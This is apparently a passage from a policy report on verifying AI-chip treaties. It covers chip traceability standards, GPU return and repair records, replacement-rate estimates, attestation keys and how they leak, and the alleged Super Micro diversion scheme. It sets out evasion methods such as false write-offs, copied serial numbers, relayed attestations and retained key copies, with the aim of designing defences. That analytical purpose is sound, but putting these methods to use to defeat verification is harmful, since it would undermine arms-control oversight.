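SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, has published standards for much of this record-keeping. Its *Specification for Device Marking* (2011) covers unique codes on bare dies and packaged chips. Another standard, E142, is a common format for recording how a product was put together. Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* says the format can describe anything from a wafer to a finished system. SEMI's *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (2019), known as T23, sets minimum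 requirements for an ID that stays with a chip from the factory to the final product.

The T23 ID is meant to reveal nothing by itself, not even what the chip is. Huntley, whose employer, PDF Solutions, sells data systems for E142, says a lot number or a count of devices could be valuable to competitors or hackers. In his account, when a module containing several dies fails, the company that designed the product sends the module's ID to the packaging company, which replies with a manufacturing report and the IDs of the dies inside. The designer then sends those IDs to the foundries, which reply directly to the designer because the designer may not want the packaging company to know what each die does.

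Every step in that process relies on a contract and a confidentiality agreement. A foreign inspector would have neither, so a treaty would have to give inspectors the right to ask for this information.

Companies have been slow to adopt E142. *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, in Semiconductor Engineering, reports that most chip companies have built custom systems that cover part of the supply chain and typically cannot share data across all of it. Packaging companies delayed adopting E142 because their profit margins are low. Huntley told the magazine that customers now insist on it and that companies without it are losing business. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the magazine also reports growing pressure from governments and data-centre operators.

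The US standards agency, NIST, held a workshop on tracing chips in January 2026, with speakers from Google, Microsoft, AMD and Intel among others. The list of presenters and panellists includes neither Nvidia nor TSMC, whose records would matter most for AI chips. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026), in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, report broad agreement that the problem was too large for any one company. But few participants wanted to give up their own systems. Participants were reluctant to expose proprietary data and had no clear view of who should pay. NIST planned to start on a prototype in mid-2026 and probably hold another workshop on its progress in spring 2027.

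A treaty could save time by adopting E142 and T23 instead of inventing new formats. But a common format wouldn't require companies to share their records, and their reluctance to do so seems to be the larger obstacle. SEMI (2025) introduced another standard, T26, for a ledger that the whole electronics supply chain could share, but acknowledged that gaps in the standards still hold back adoption.

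### How a faulty chip goes back

A GPU's memory has spare rows, and the GPU substitutes one whenever a row fails. Nvidia's *RMA Policy* (return merchandise authorisation, or permission to send a product back) gives limits for these replacements. For example, if a bank of memory has already had eight rows replaced and needs a ninth, the GPU raises a failure flag. The GPU qualifies for return once Nvidia's diagnostic program has confirmed the flag.

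The technician also has to rule out the rest of the server as the source of the fault. NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023) recommends reinstalling the board, trying a known good board in its place and, if possible, trying the suspect board in another server. The technician then sends Nvidia the diagnostic logs. An inspector who visited during this testing could find two boards away from their listed places for an innocent reason.

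Nvidia checks that the customer is entitled to support, using the account and, where applicable, the serial number. According to Nvidia's enterprise support guide, the entitlement belongs to one company, cannot be transferred, and may end when the product changes owners. A second owner therefore has less reason to contact Nvidia, so Nvidia's records probably get much worse after a resale.

If Nvidia accepts the claim, the customer returns the board and gets a replacement. The returned board can be repaired and reused, resold or scrapped. Customers can also buy spares for some Nvidia systems and manage them on site, as Nvidia's *Enterprise Support Services* describes.

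A simple replacement can put several records out of date. Suppose the registry lists board 1001, with die X, in slot 3, and a technician replaces it with board 2002, which has die Y. The owner and Nvidia each have to record the exchange. If board 2002 was a spare the owner already had on site, perhaps nobody outside the building will hear about the change until the owner reports it.

Repairing a board can do more damage to the record than replacing it, even if nobody deliberately copies or moves a serial number. The repair shop might find that only the GPU on board 1001 is faulty, remove the package containing die X, solder on another containing die Z, and send the board out again with the same 1001 sticker. A registry of board numbers would show no change, but it would no longer cover die X. Die X could end up in an undeclared server if the shop later got it working. A treaty registry would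 need to list dies as well as boards, and repair shops would have to report every package they removed.

### Replacements in a cluster of 100,000

Published figures mostly count interrupted training runs, not replaced chips, so the replacement rate takes some estimating.

The best recent data come from Meta, where Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPU or its memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions, or 32%. If a server holds eight GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers and at that rate would have about 10,500 interruptions a year, some 3,300 of them from GPU faults. They also report that a cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes, which is about 29,000 a year, or 9,200 GPU faults if the share stays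 the same.

Many of those faults would not lead to a replacement. *Leto* (2026) cites ByteDance figures showing that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarts resolved 73%. One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. Meta engineers traced 37 interruptions, all involving corrupted data or numerical errors, to seven servers.

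If restarts fix GPU faults about as often as they fix other failures, between 27% and 77% of the faults would remain. That gives roughly 900 to 7,100 replacements a year, or about 1% to 7% of the cluster. The true figure could be lower, because operators can clear some of the remaining faults by resetting the GPU. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes many serious errors on the Delta supercomputer in Illinois that needed only a reset or a reboot. Delta's operators did replace GPUs whose memory repairs failed repeatedly. The figure could also be higher, because technicians may replace chips that never interrupted a job.

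Other figures are broadly consistent with this range, although some are higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2% to 5% of hardware failed each month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If that rate is per server, 12,500 servers would have 3,000 to 7,500 failures a year, including faults in parts other than GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* puts the rate in Meta's older figures, from training Llama 3 in 2024, at about 9% a year, but these too were interruptions. *GPU Useful Life*, a set of research notes, attributes to the analyst Dylan Patel a claim that 15% of deployed Blackwell GPUs, a recent Nvidia generation, needed to be returned, mostly because of early failures. This claim deserves less weight because it is second-hand.

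A bad batch could raise the rate well above any of these. GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted only about 2.8 years on average, and some failed much earlier than expected (*GATE* (2025)).

Even a failure rate of 1% to 7% a year would mean 200,000 to 1.4 million annual replacements among the estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. This matters for a treaty because a country with a million chips could report 10,000 working ones as dead, move them to a secret site and still have a believable failure rate.

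One defence is to make owners hand over a dead chip for every chip they write off. Inspectors would have to identify the dead chips by the codes on their packages, which somebody could have changed. Still, a government that falsely wrote off 10,000 chips would have to find 10,000 dead ones of the right model, which is much harder than filling in 10,000 forms.

### Chips that never go back to Nvidia

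A return can show Nvidia where a chip has gone since the sale. If Nvidia's records show that a board went to a company in Malaysia and a return request for it comes from Shenzhen, investigators have a lead. The mismatch isn't proof of smuggling, because the owner may have resold the board legally or somebody may have mistyped the serial number.

Returns have exposed diverted chips before. Nitza Basoco of Teradyne, which makes chip-testing equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering about returns that a previous employer had investigated. The chips had failed tests somewhere in the supply chain, and somebody had sold them anyway, presumably to customers who didn't know.

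People who know that their chips are smuggled have good reason not to send them to Nvidia for repair. Nvidia also cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so an independent repair trade has grown up there. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, cites two repair companies in Shenzhen, which said they were among around a dozen small companies repairing advanced Nvidia chips. They mostly fixed H100s, which the United States banned from sale to China in 2022, before their launch. One of the two had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and started on AI chips in late 2024. It could repair up to 500 AI chips a month, charged $1,400 to $2,800 for each, and had a test room with space for 256 servers. The other could repair up to 200 a month. Buying, selling and repairing these chips is legal in China.

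Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved support was a "nonstarter", which is hard to square with that much business.

The number of repairs gives only a rough idea of how many chips were in use. At full capacity, the two companies would repair 8,400 chips a year. People in the industry said that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, so the two would be serving about 17,000 to 42,000 chips. But if only 7% of chips needed repair each year, which is the top of the range for replacements, they would be serving 120,000. Some of the chips may have entered China legally, since Nvidia sold the older A100 there for about two years before the ban.

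Repair shops handle the boards and could record their serial numbers, which might give investigators information that Nvidia's records lack. A treaty could require the shops to report those numbers, but the shops are in China, and the Chinese government would decide how strictly to enforce the rule.

Nvidia's own records would not convince a rival state either, because Nvidia keeps them to settle warranty claims and improve its products. A Chinese inspector given a copy would have to trust Nvidia, much as Crypto AG's customers trusted that company. A false entry would be harder to hide if inspectors compared the copy with TSMC's wafer records in Taiwan and the memory makers' shipping records in South Korea. If one country designed, made and packaged a chip and also supplied its memory, inspectors would have no foreign factory records to compare.

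## Secret keys built into chips, and what happens when they leak

Because the ID that a factory writes into a die is easy to copy, some chip makers add an identity key, a secret number that stays inside the chip. The chip signs its answers with this key, so an inspector can check which chip is answering without learning the key. Nvidia puts an identity key in every H100. Cloud customers use it to confirm that a rented GPU is genuine before they send it private data, and an inspector could use it to check a declared GPU.

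### How a GPU gets its key

Identity keys of this kind come in pairs. The chip signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the maker generated the pair properly, it is impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

A maker can generate the key pair on a secure computer in the factory and then write the private key into the chip. This is simple, but a copy of the private key exists outside the chip, at least briefly. Alternatively, a circuit on the chip can generate the pair and output only the public key. Nobody in the factory then sees the private key, provided the circuit works as its designers describe.

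The chip can store its key in fuses, microscopic links that the factory permanently alters to represent ones and zeros. According to Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023), Nvidia burns a private key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the public key and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacturing. The mention of copies suggests that Nvidia generates the keys outside the chip. Only one small security processor inside the GPU can read the fused key, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent analysis of Nvidia's system.

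Nvidia also issues a certificate for each GPU, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. All of these certificates ultimately depend on Nvidia's root signing key. Using the root key on a production line every day would be risky, so Nvidia uses it to sign intermediate keys, and uses one of those to sign the GPU's certificate. AMD has a similar arrangement for its server processors. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD keeps its root key in secure hardware and uses it only to sign one intermediate key for each processor family.

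The H100 signs its reports with an attestation key rather than directly with its identity key. Each time it restarts, it derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. If somebody changes the firmware, the attestation key changes too.

### One challenge and one answer

The GPU has a private attestation key a with a matching public key A, and a private identity key d with a matching public key D. Nertney and *EnclaveX* (2026) describe an exchange that, with an inspector asking the questions, would go roughly as follows.

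1. The inspector picks a random number r, at least 128 bits long, and sends it to the GPU.

2. The GPU measures its firmware and settings, which gives a report m. It then computes the signature s = Sign(a; r, m).

3. The GPU sends back r, m and s, together with its certificates. One of these is Sign(d; A), in which the identity key vouches for the attestation key.

4. The inspector follows the certificates from A to D and on up to Nvidia's root, using a trusted copy of the root certificate.

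5. The inspector asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked (cancelled) any of the certificates.

6. The inspector uses A to check s, confirms that r is the number from step 1, and compares m with the values Nvidia publishes for approved firmware.

The signed report is called an attestation. A cheat can't reuse an old one, because it would contain the wrong r, and the chance of the same 128-bit number coming up again is negligible.

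Asking a chip to sign a challenge with its secret key is a much better test than reading a sticker. The replica servers in the Super Micro case had labels but no working chips, so they could not have signed a challenge. But the test can't detect undeclared chips, because they will never receive a challenge.

Revoking a GPU's certificate also does not disable the chip. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* only recommends that the user stop using the device and get a replacement. An H100 has an ordinary mode that needs no attestation, so a chip with a revoked certificate could still be used to train models. If a treaty required replacements, 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion.

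Whoever controls the revocation list has some power over other countries. If the US government ordered Nvidia to cancel the certificates of 100,000 chips in China, those chips would start failing inspections even though nobody had tampered with them. A treaty would probably need a joint body to run the list.

### Keys from random variation in the silicon

A chip can also derive its key from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences that manufacturing leaves between chips. One common type uses the pattern of 0s and 1s that appears in SRAM when it powers up. Talukder and colleagues identified manufacturers from this pattern, but a PUF relies on the part of it that is unique to each chip.

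At the factory, the chip powers up, reads the pattern from a block of cells and turns it into a key. It also stores correction data, because noise and temperature will change the values of a few cells the next time it starts. On each later start, the chip reads the pattern again, corrects the errors and produces the same key. The key disappears when the power goes off, so a laboratory that opens an unpowered chip finds no key stored in fuses.

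"Unclonable" is an exaggeration. In 2013 Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues in Berlin read the SRAM pattern of one chip and used a focused ion beam to give a second chip the same pattern. Another type of PUF sends two signals through the chip along paths that the challenge selects, and its answer depends on which arrives first. A 64-stage version has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, far too many to record. But Rührmair and colleagues showed in 2010 that a computer could predict the other answers with 99% accuracy from fewer than 3,000 recorded ones.

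A more basic limitation for a treaty is that a cheat can use the key without the chip. A PUF makes it hard to build a second chip that produces the same key, but if the factory secretly reads out the key on the first day, any ordinary computer can sign with it.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies individual GPUs without the maker's keys, using small differences in how quickly they access their memory. Inspectors would then not have to trust the maker to be honest. Before they relied on this method, someone would need to test whether a cheater could record and imitate the timings.

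### When one chip's key gets out

Someone who extracts a single chip's key can impersonate that chip from any computer. Once the extraction is discovered, the maker can revoke that chip's certificate, which ends the damage if inspectors check the list of revoked certificates. A criminal who sells the key may expose the theft, but a government that secretly extracts keys from its own chips has no reason to tell anyone.

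Most of the public evidence concerns Intel and AMD server processors, which have their own attestation keys. Both companies sell attestation as part of confidential computing, which is meant to keep a customer's data private even from the server's owner. In 2021 Buhren and colleagues showed that they could extract AMD's keys by disturbing the processor's voltage. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that the attack worked on three generations of processor design. However, the attack generally required opening the server's case.

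*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) describes an attack on newer machines that uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but this team built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. They used patterns in the traffic to recover an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports for any computer. They also extracted signing keys from a program that AMD's latest processors were supposed to protect.

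Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

That position is defensible for cloud computing, where customers can choose a provider they trust to guard the building. Under a treaty, the government guarding the building is the one suspected of cheating. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that the machine producing attestations belong to a neutral third party with no reason to cheat. This would work for a dedicated auditing computer, but inspectors need attestations from the chips in the suspect's own data centre. Nvidia's promises have a similar limit. Nertney lists basic physical attacks among the threats the H100 should resist, but puts sophisticated ones out of scope.

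An attack published in May 2026 needs no physical access. AMD designed its EPYC processors so that stealing a key through old, faulty firmware would not compromise newer firmware. In simplified form, the chip derives the secret for firmware version v by taking a secret seed stored in its fuses and applying a one-way function H to it 255 − v times. Someone with version 5's secret can apply H once more to get version 4's, but can't work backwards to version 6's.

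Shen and Qin extracted the seed itself from Milan-generation chips using only software. Anyone with the seed can calculate the secret for every firmware version. An owner could therefore forge a report that the chip was running any firmware, and no firmware update would restore trust in that chip.

AMD's published reply, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, covers the first half of the attack and calls it a legacy problem that the company mitigated in 2021. AMD told the researchers that it saw no need to act on the second half because it depended on the first. The reply makes sense if the owner wants the machine to stay secure and keeps its firmware current. But Shen and Qin assume that the attacker controls the machine and can put the old firmware back. The first code the processor runs doesn't prevent this, and that code can't be changed.

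AMD probably couldn't fix the problem by revoking certificates, because it can't tell which chips' seeds have leaked. The safe choice would be to distrust the whole generation, including every honest owner's chips.

These results are for processors, not Nvidia's GPUs, but they weaken Ansari's argument that tampering with thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible, because an attack that runs as software can be repeated on another machine for very little money.

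### When someone steals the maker's stored keys

In March 2011 intruders broke into RSA, a security company that made SecurID tokens. *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On* (Ladkin, 2021) explains that each token shows a six-digit number that changes about every 60 seconds, and the computer the user is logging in to calculates the same number. Both calculations start from a secret seed unique to the token. The intruders, whom Ladkin describes as a Chinese state actor, stole the seeds.

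A thief who has a token's seed can calculate its numbers without the token. More than 40 million tokens were affected, according to CNNMoney. In June RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor. It offered replacement tokens to some customers (ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011)). Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* reports that Lockheed replaced 45,000 tokens.

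The theft was enormous, but it only let the thieves imitate tokens that RSA had already made. The seeds alone did not let them invent new customers. RSA and its customers could cancel the old tokens and mail out new ones, which is reasonable for a cheap plastic fob but would be very expensive for an AI chip.

Spy agencies reportedly tried something similar with phones. In February 2015 The Intercept published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. They described how the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had broken into Gemalto, which made about two billion SIM cards a year. Each card holds a secret key that the phone company also needs, so Gemalto had to send the phone company a copy. According to the documents, GCHQ had collected about 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia by June 2010.

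Gemalto replied within a week that the agencies probably had attacked it in 2010 and 2011, but that the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It also said it had never sold cards to the Somali operator. A week is a short time to rule out a theft five years earlier by two of the world's most capable intelligence agencies. But the documents describe GCHQ intercepting keys from several companies, so both accounts could be partly true.

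RSA and Gemalto were vulnerable because their systems needed a second copy of every secret. DARPA's SHIELD chiplet would probably have needed one too, because a central server had to check its encrypted answers. With key pairs, the maker has to keep only the public keys, and a thief who steals those gains very little. Nvidia's design has this advantage if Nvidia has destroyed its copies of the private keys.

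### When the root key leaks

Someone who steals a maker's root key can generate any number of new key pairs and certify them as belonging to genuine chips. If the maker revokes the root, every real chip that depends on it loses its proof of identity as well. The maker would then have to issue new certificates to the real chips, which it could do safely only if it had a reliable list of their public keys.

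A country with too many chips can use imaginary ones to stand in for real chips that it has moved. Suppose chip 1001 is in a secret data centre. The government generates a new key pair, uses the stolen root key to certify that it belongs to chip 1001, and installs it in a cheap computer at the declared site. That computer would pass a check against a registry that listed only serial numbers, but it would fail if the registry listed the chip's original public key. A treaty should therefore require every chip's public key to be recorded when the chip is made, with copies of the list kept in several countries.

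There is no public case of a stolen Nvidia or AMD root key. The closest parallel is a 2023 leak of keys for Intel Boot Guard, which makes a computer run only start-up code that its manufacturer has signed. Criminals broke into MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and published its files after demanding a ransom. Binarly, a firmware security company, found private Boot Guard keys for more than 100 MSI products in the files. Intel said that the computer's manufacturer generates these keys and that they were not Intel's own signing keys.

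That was correct, but it did little to help MSI's customers. A fingerprint of the manufacturer's key is permanently fused into each machine, so anyone with the leaked key can sign start-up code that those machines will accept for as long as they last. The keys approved software and did not identify individual machines, so the leak did not let anyone forge a machine's identity. It does show that a company can lose control of a key that its hardware cannot reject.

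In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its certificates for signing software, along with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but other people used them to sign malware, and Windows would still load some drivers signed with them. Cancelling a key or letting it expire helps only if the computers that check signatures reject those made with it.

### When the keys are easy to guess

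An attacker can sometimes work out a private key from the public key instead of stealing it. The German company Infineon made security chips that generated their own keys, which is normally the safer method. The keys were for RSA, the encryption method that the token company is named after. RSA multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to give a public number N. Anyone who can split N back into p and q has the private key.

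Infineon's software saved time by choosing only primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a fixed number, the product of many small primes, and only k and a vary. For a common size of key, there should have been around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ primes to choose from, and the formula left around 2³⁰⁰. That is still far too many to try one by one. But Nemec, Sys and colleagues, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, found a shortcut in 2017 that exploited the pattern. They estimated that breaking one key of this size would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing time.

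Estonia had issued about 760,000 identity cards with these chips, in a country of 1.3 million people. Citizens used them to sign contracts and vote online. The government learned of the flaw at the end of August 2017 and suspended the cards' certificates in early November. The chips also supported a signing method without the flaw, so holders could update their cards, many of them from home.

This good outcome depended on three pieces of luck. The people who found the flaw told the government. The formula leaves a recognisable trace in N, so anyone could quickly tell which keys were weak. And the chips had a second method to fall back on. An AI chip whose only identity key is stored in fuses would have no second method.

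Breaking all 760,000 keys at $20,000 each would have cost about $15 billion, enough to deter most criminals. An AI chip is a more attractive target. If 10,000 AI chips had the same flaw, a government could break their keys for $200 million to $400 million, and Scher and Thiergart assume that governments might spend billions on evasion. If the maker or a spy agency had planted the flaw on purpose, it would presumably know a cheaper way to break the keys.

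### A correct answer from the wrong place

A correct answer proves only that someone holds the key. The chip could be in another building, or someone with a copy of the key could have answered instead.

The simplest trick is a relay. An inspector sends a challenge to a declared data centre, a computer there forwards it to the real GPU in another city, and the answer comes back the same way. The signature is valid and the number r is correct, so the cheater doesn't need to steal a key. Even the replica servers in the Super Micro case could have passed this check if their owner had kept a connection to the real ones.

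Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a version of this with Nvidia hardware. An H100's memory sits inside its package, where a device like theirs can't easily reach it, but they didn't need access to it. They had broken the attestation of the Intel processor that was supposed to verify the rest of the server, so they could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran GPU workloads without the promised protection and still passed the check.

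*Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that someone who communicates with a machine only over a network can't tell from standard attestation where the machine is, or whether somebody is relaying its answers. Engineers have tried to fix this by tying the attestation to the network connection that carries it. A team led by Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, tested seven ways of doing so, and none prevented relays, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected products included the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp data privately.

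A genuine chip can also sign a false report. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack that uses a device costing under $200. The device silently discards some of the data a processor sends to memory, so the processor later reads old values as if they were current. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the team could overwrite the record of what software an Intel machine had started with, so that software under the attacker's control could pass as trusted. The attacker needs control of the server and brief physical access to it, both of which a government would have in its own data centre.

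A cheat who has copied a chip's key can move the chip to a bunker with no outside connection, which a relay doesn't allow. With a relay, the real chip must stay connected to something that can pass on challenges. Relaying also adds a delay, which is why some proposals would locate chips by signal delay.

### Copies that the maker keeps

A government that makes its own chips can save each private key as the factory generates it, so it does not have to extract keys from finished chips. The H100's keys are 384 bits, or 48 bytes, long. At that length, the private keys of all 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world would take up about one gigabyte, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

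Suppose such a government declares 100,000 chips, then moves 10,000 of them to a secret site and leaves an ordinary server holding copies of their keys in the declared data centre. Inspectors abroad send a challenge to each declared chip and get 100,000 correct answers. Nobody has opened a chip, so there is no physical tampering to find. Each key is used in only one place, so there are no duplicates to notice, and the inspectors don't know that any keys need revoking. They would discover that the chips were missing only by visiting the data centre.

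The same difficulty applies to foreign chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that nothing in the design of remote attestation stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from working together to produce valid attestations. A Chinese inspector checking American data centres would have to trust Nvidia's statement that it destroyed every copy of the private keys. That statement may well be true, but Nvidia can't prove it, because no inspection can rule out a remaining copy.

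Estonia's experience suggests that a government can be wrong for years about how its chips' keys were generated. Its contract required each identity card to generate its own private key on the chip. In 2018 the Estonian police sued Gemalto, the manufacturer, for €152 million, alleging that it had generated keys outside the chips. Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, described the evidence in 2020. Some cards belonging to different people had the same private key, which would be practically impossible if each chip had properly generated its own. The two sides settled for a small fraction of the claim, and there was no sign that Gemalto had meant to spy on anyone. But the practice was discovered only because of a careless mistake, which a government that meant to keep copies of the keys would avoid.

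A treaty could make secret copies of keys harder to keep by requiring chips to generate their own keys, with foreign inspectors present when the factory certifies them. It could also require a published design for the part of the chip that handles keys. Ansari mentions two such designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, which researchers have recommended for chips that would enforce AI rules. Inspectors would still have to cut open a sample of chips to confirm that the factory had followed the published design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the problems that need further research.

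Inspectors could also install a second key themselves. AMD's processors already accept an extra key from a cloud company, but Shen and Qin explain that this key is protected in transit by the chip's original key. A maker with a copy of the original could therefore intercept the new one. Inspectors would have to load their key by a separate route, into a part of the chip that the maker couldn't read, and they would be relying on the maker's design for that too.

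The keys would be most useful during a visit. An inspector could disconnect a server from every network and send the challenge over a cable, which would rule out a relay. A small computer with a copied key could still sign the answer. To rule that out, the inspector could also time the chip on a large calculation based on the random number r, because a small computer could not do the calculation as fast as an H100.

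## Genuine AI chips diverted despite serial numbers, 2022 to 2026

A chip with a secret key can prove that it is genuine, even if it has been smuggled. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands there anyway, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the research centre CSET.

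The same problem had already arisen with cheaper chips. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, investigators kept finding Western chips in Russian missiles and drones. Many were ordinary commercial parts with a lot code and a date code but no serial number. The date code can show whether a chip was made after an export ban. The manufacturer's records can link the lot code to the distributor that bought the batch. But a distributor may split one batch among dozens of customers, some of whom resell, so the code alone can't show which of them supplied Russia.

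AI chips have individual numbers, which should make them easier to trace. But while investigators can recover chips from a missile after it has been fired, a smuggled AI chip stays in a Chinese data centre, where American officials can't read its number.

### What a test for diversion needs

Examining a diverted chip reveals nothing wrong, so an inspector needs a record of where the chip should be and a way to find out where it is. If a registry lists chip 1001 at a data centre in Kuala Lumpur and somebody installs it in Shenzhen, its label, serial number and signed answers will all still be correct.

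Better authentication could even help smugglers, because a wary customer can confirm that a stranger's chip is genuine by having it sign a challenge.

Inspectors still need authentication at the place where the chip is supposed to be, since smugglers may leave something there to be counted.

### Copied serial numbers

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information described how smugglers were getting past manufacturers' checks. The US Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to look into how its products had reached China, and Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. According to Reuters' summary, *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up*, some customers copied the serial numbers of their Super Micro servers and attached them to other servers they had access to. In some cases smugglers also altered the serial number in the server's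 operating system. Five people involved in smuggling said they had so far escaped detection in Super Micro's inspections.

An unnamed person close to Super Micro gave the account of the copying, and smugglers may exaggerate their skill. But both tricks are technically easy. A label can be reprinted, and whoever runs the machine controls the number that the operating system displays. An inspector who reads the number from both the sticker and the screen therefore does not have two independent checks.

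Nobody was likely to notice the duplicate numbers, because the original servers were presumably in China, where Super Micro's inspectors would never see them.

### Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court, so the indictment's claims against both remain allegations.

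The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how servers were allegedly diverted to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1. Company-1 ordered the servers and declared that it would use them itself. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

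Liaw was in a hurry because new American export restrictions were due to start on 13 May, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*. In January, Liaw had texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Company-1 had been Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer worldwide in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue.

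The orders worried Super Micro's compliance team, which put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang responded by working to get the holds removed. They also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

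Someone on the compliance team had evidently asked a good question, since a company that buys thousands of AI servers has to plug them in somewhere. If each server held eight GPUs, the 2,107 units in a later audit would have contained about 17,000 chips and drawn roughly 17 megawatts. Electricity bills would have been harder to fake than a lease, particularly if the auditor had requested them directly from the power company.

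### The August 2025 audit

Super Micro planned a stricter audit of Company-1's warehouses for August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers were in China. The Department of Justice alleges that Sun and Chang filled the warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes.

Gerut reports that Sun expected to need about 100 people to move the fake hardware, as well as forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. The indictment says that Super Micro's compliance worker was off site during the audit, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Sun texted Liaw afterwards that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days.

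The audit had most of what is needed to detect diversion: Super Micro knew what it had sold, Company-1 had said where the servers were, and Super Micro sent someone to inspect them. If the allegations are true, the inspection failed because that person wasn't at the site and because boxed replicas are hard to tell from boxed servers by sight.

The second weakness has a simple remedy. An auditor could choose five boxes at random, connect each server to power and have its GPUs sign a challenge. Testing one server at a time would take about eight kilowatts, which a warehouse can probably supply. If every box held a replica, the first one tested would fail. Even if half of the servers were real, the chance of choosing five real ones would be about 3%. The auditor would have to choose the boxes, though, and a "friendly" auditor could let the host choose them.

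### The hair dryer

In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own officer to check on the same customer's purchases. Before the visit, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the replicas from August. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them onto the replicas and their boxes, then repacked everything. Sun then introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions.

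A sticker moved intact is still a genuine label with a genuine number, so a registry lookup would have confirmed that Super Micro had sold that server to Company-1.

Surveillance cameras recorded the work. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. Prosecutors have not said publicly what first led them to the scheme. The published evidence is mostly the men's messages and the camera images, and nothing in it suggests that the scheme was discovered through a serial number.

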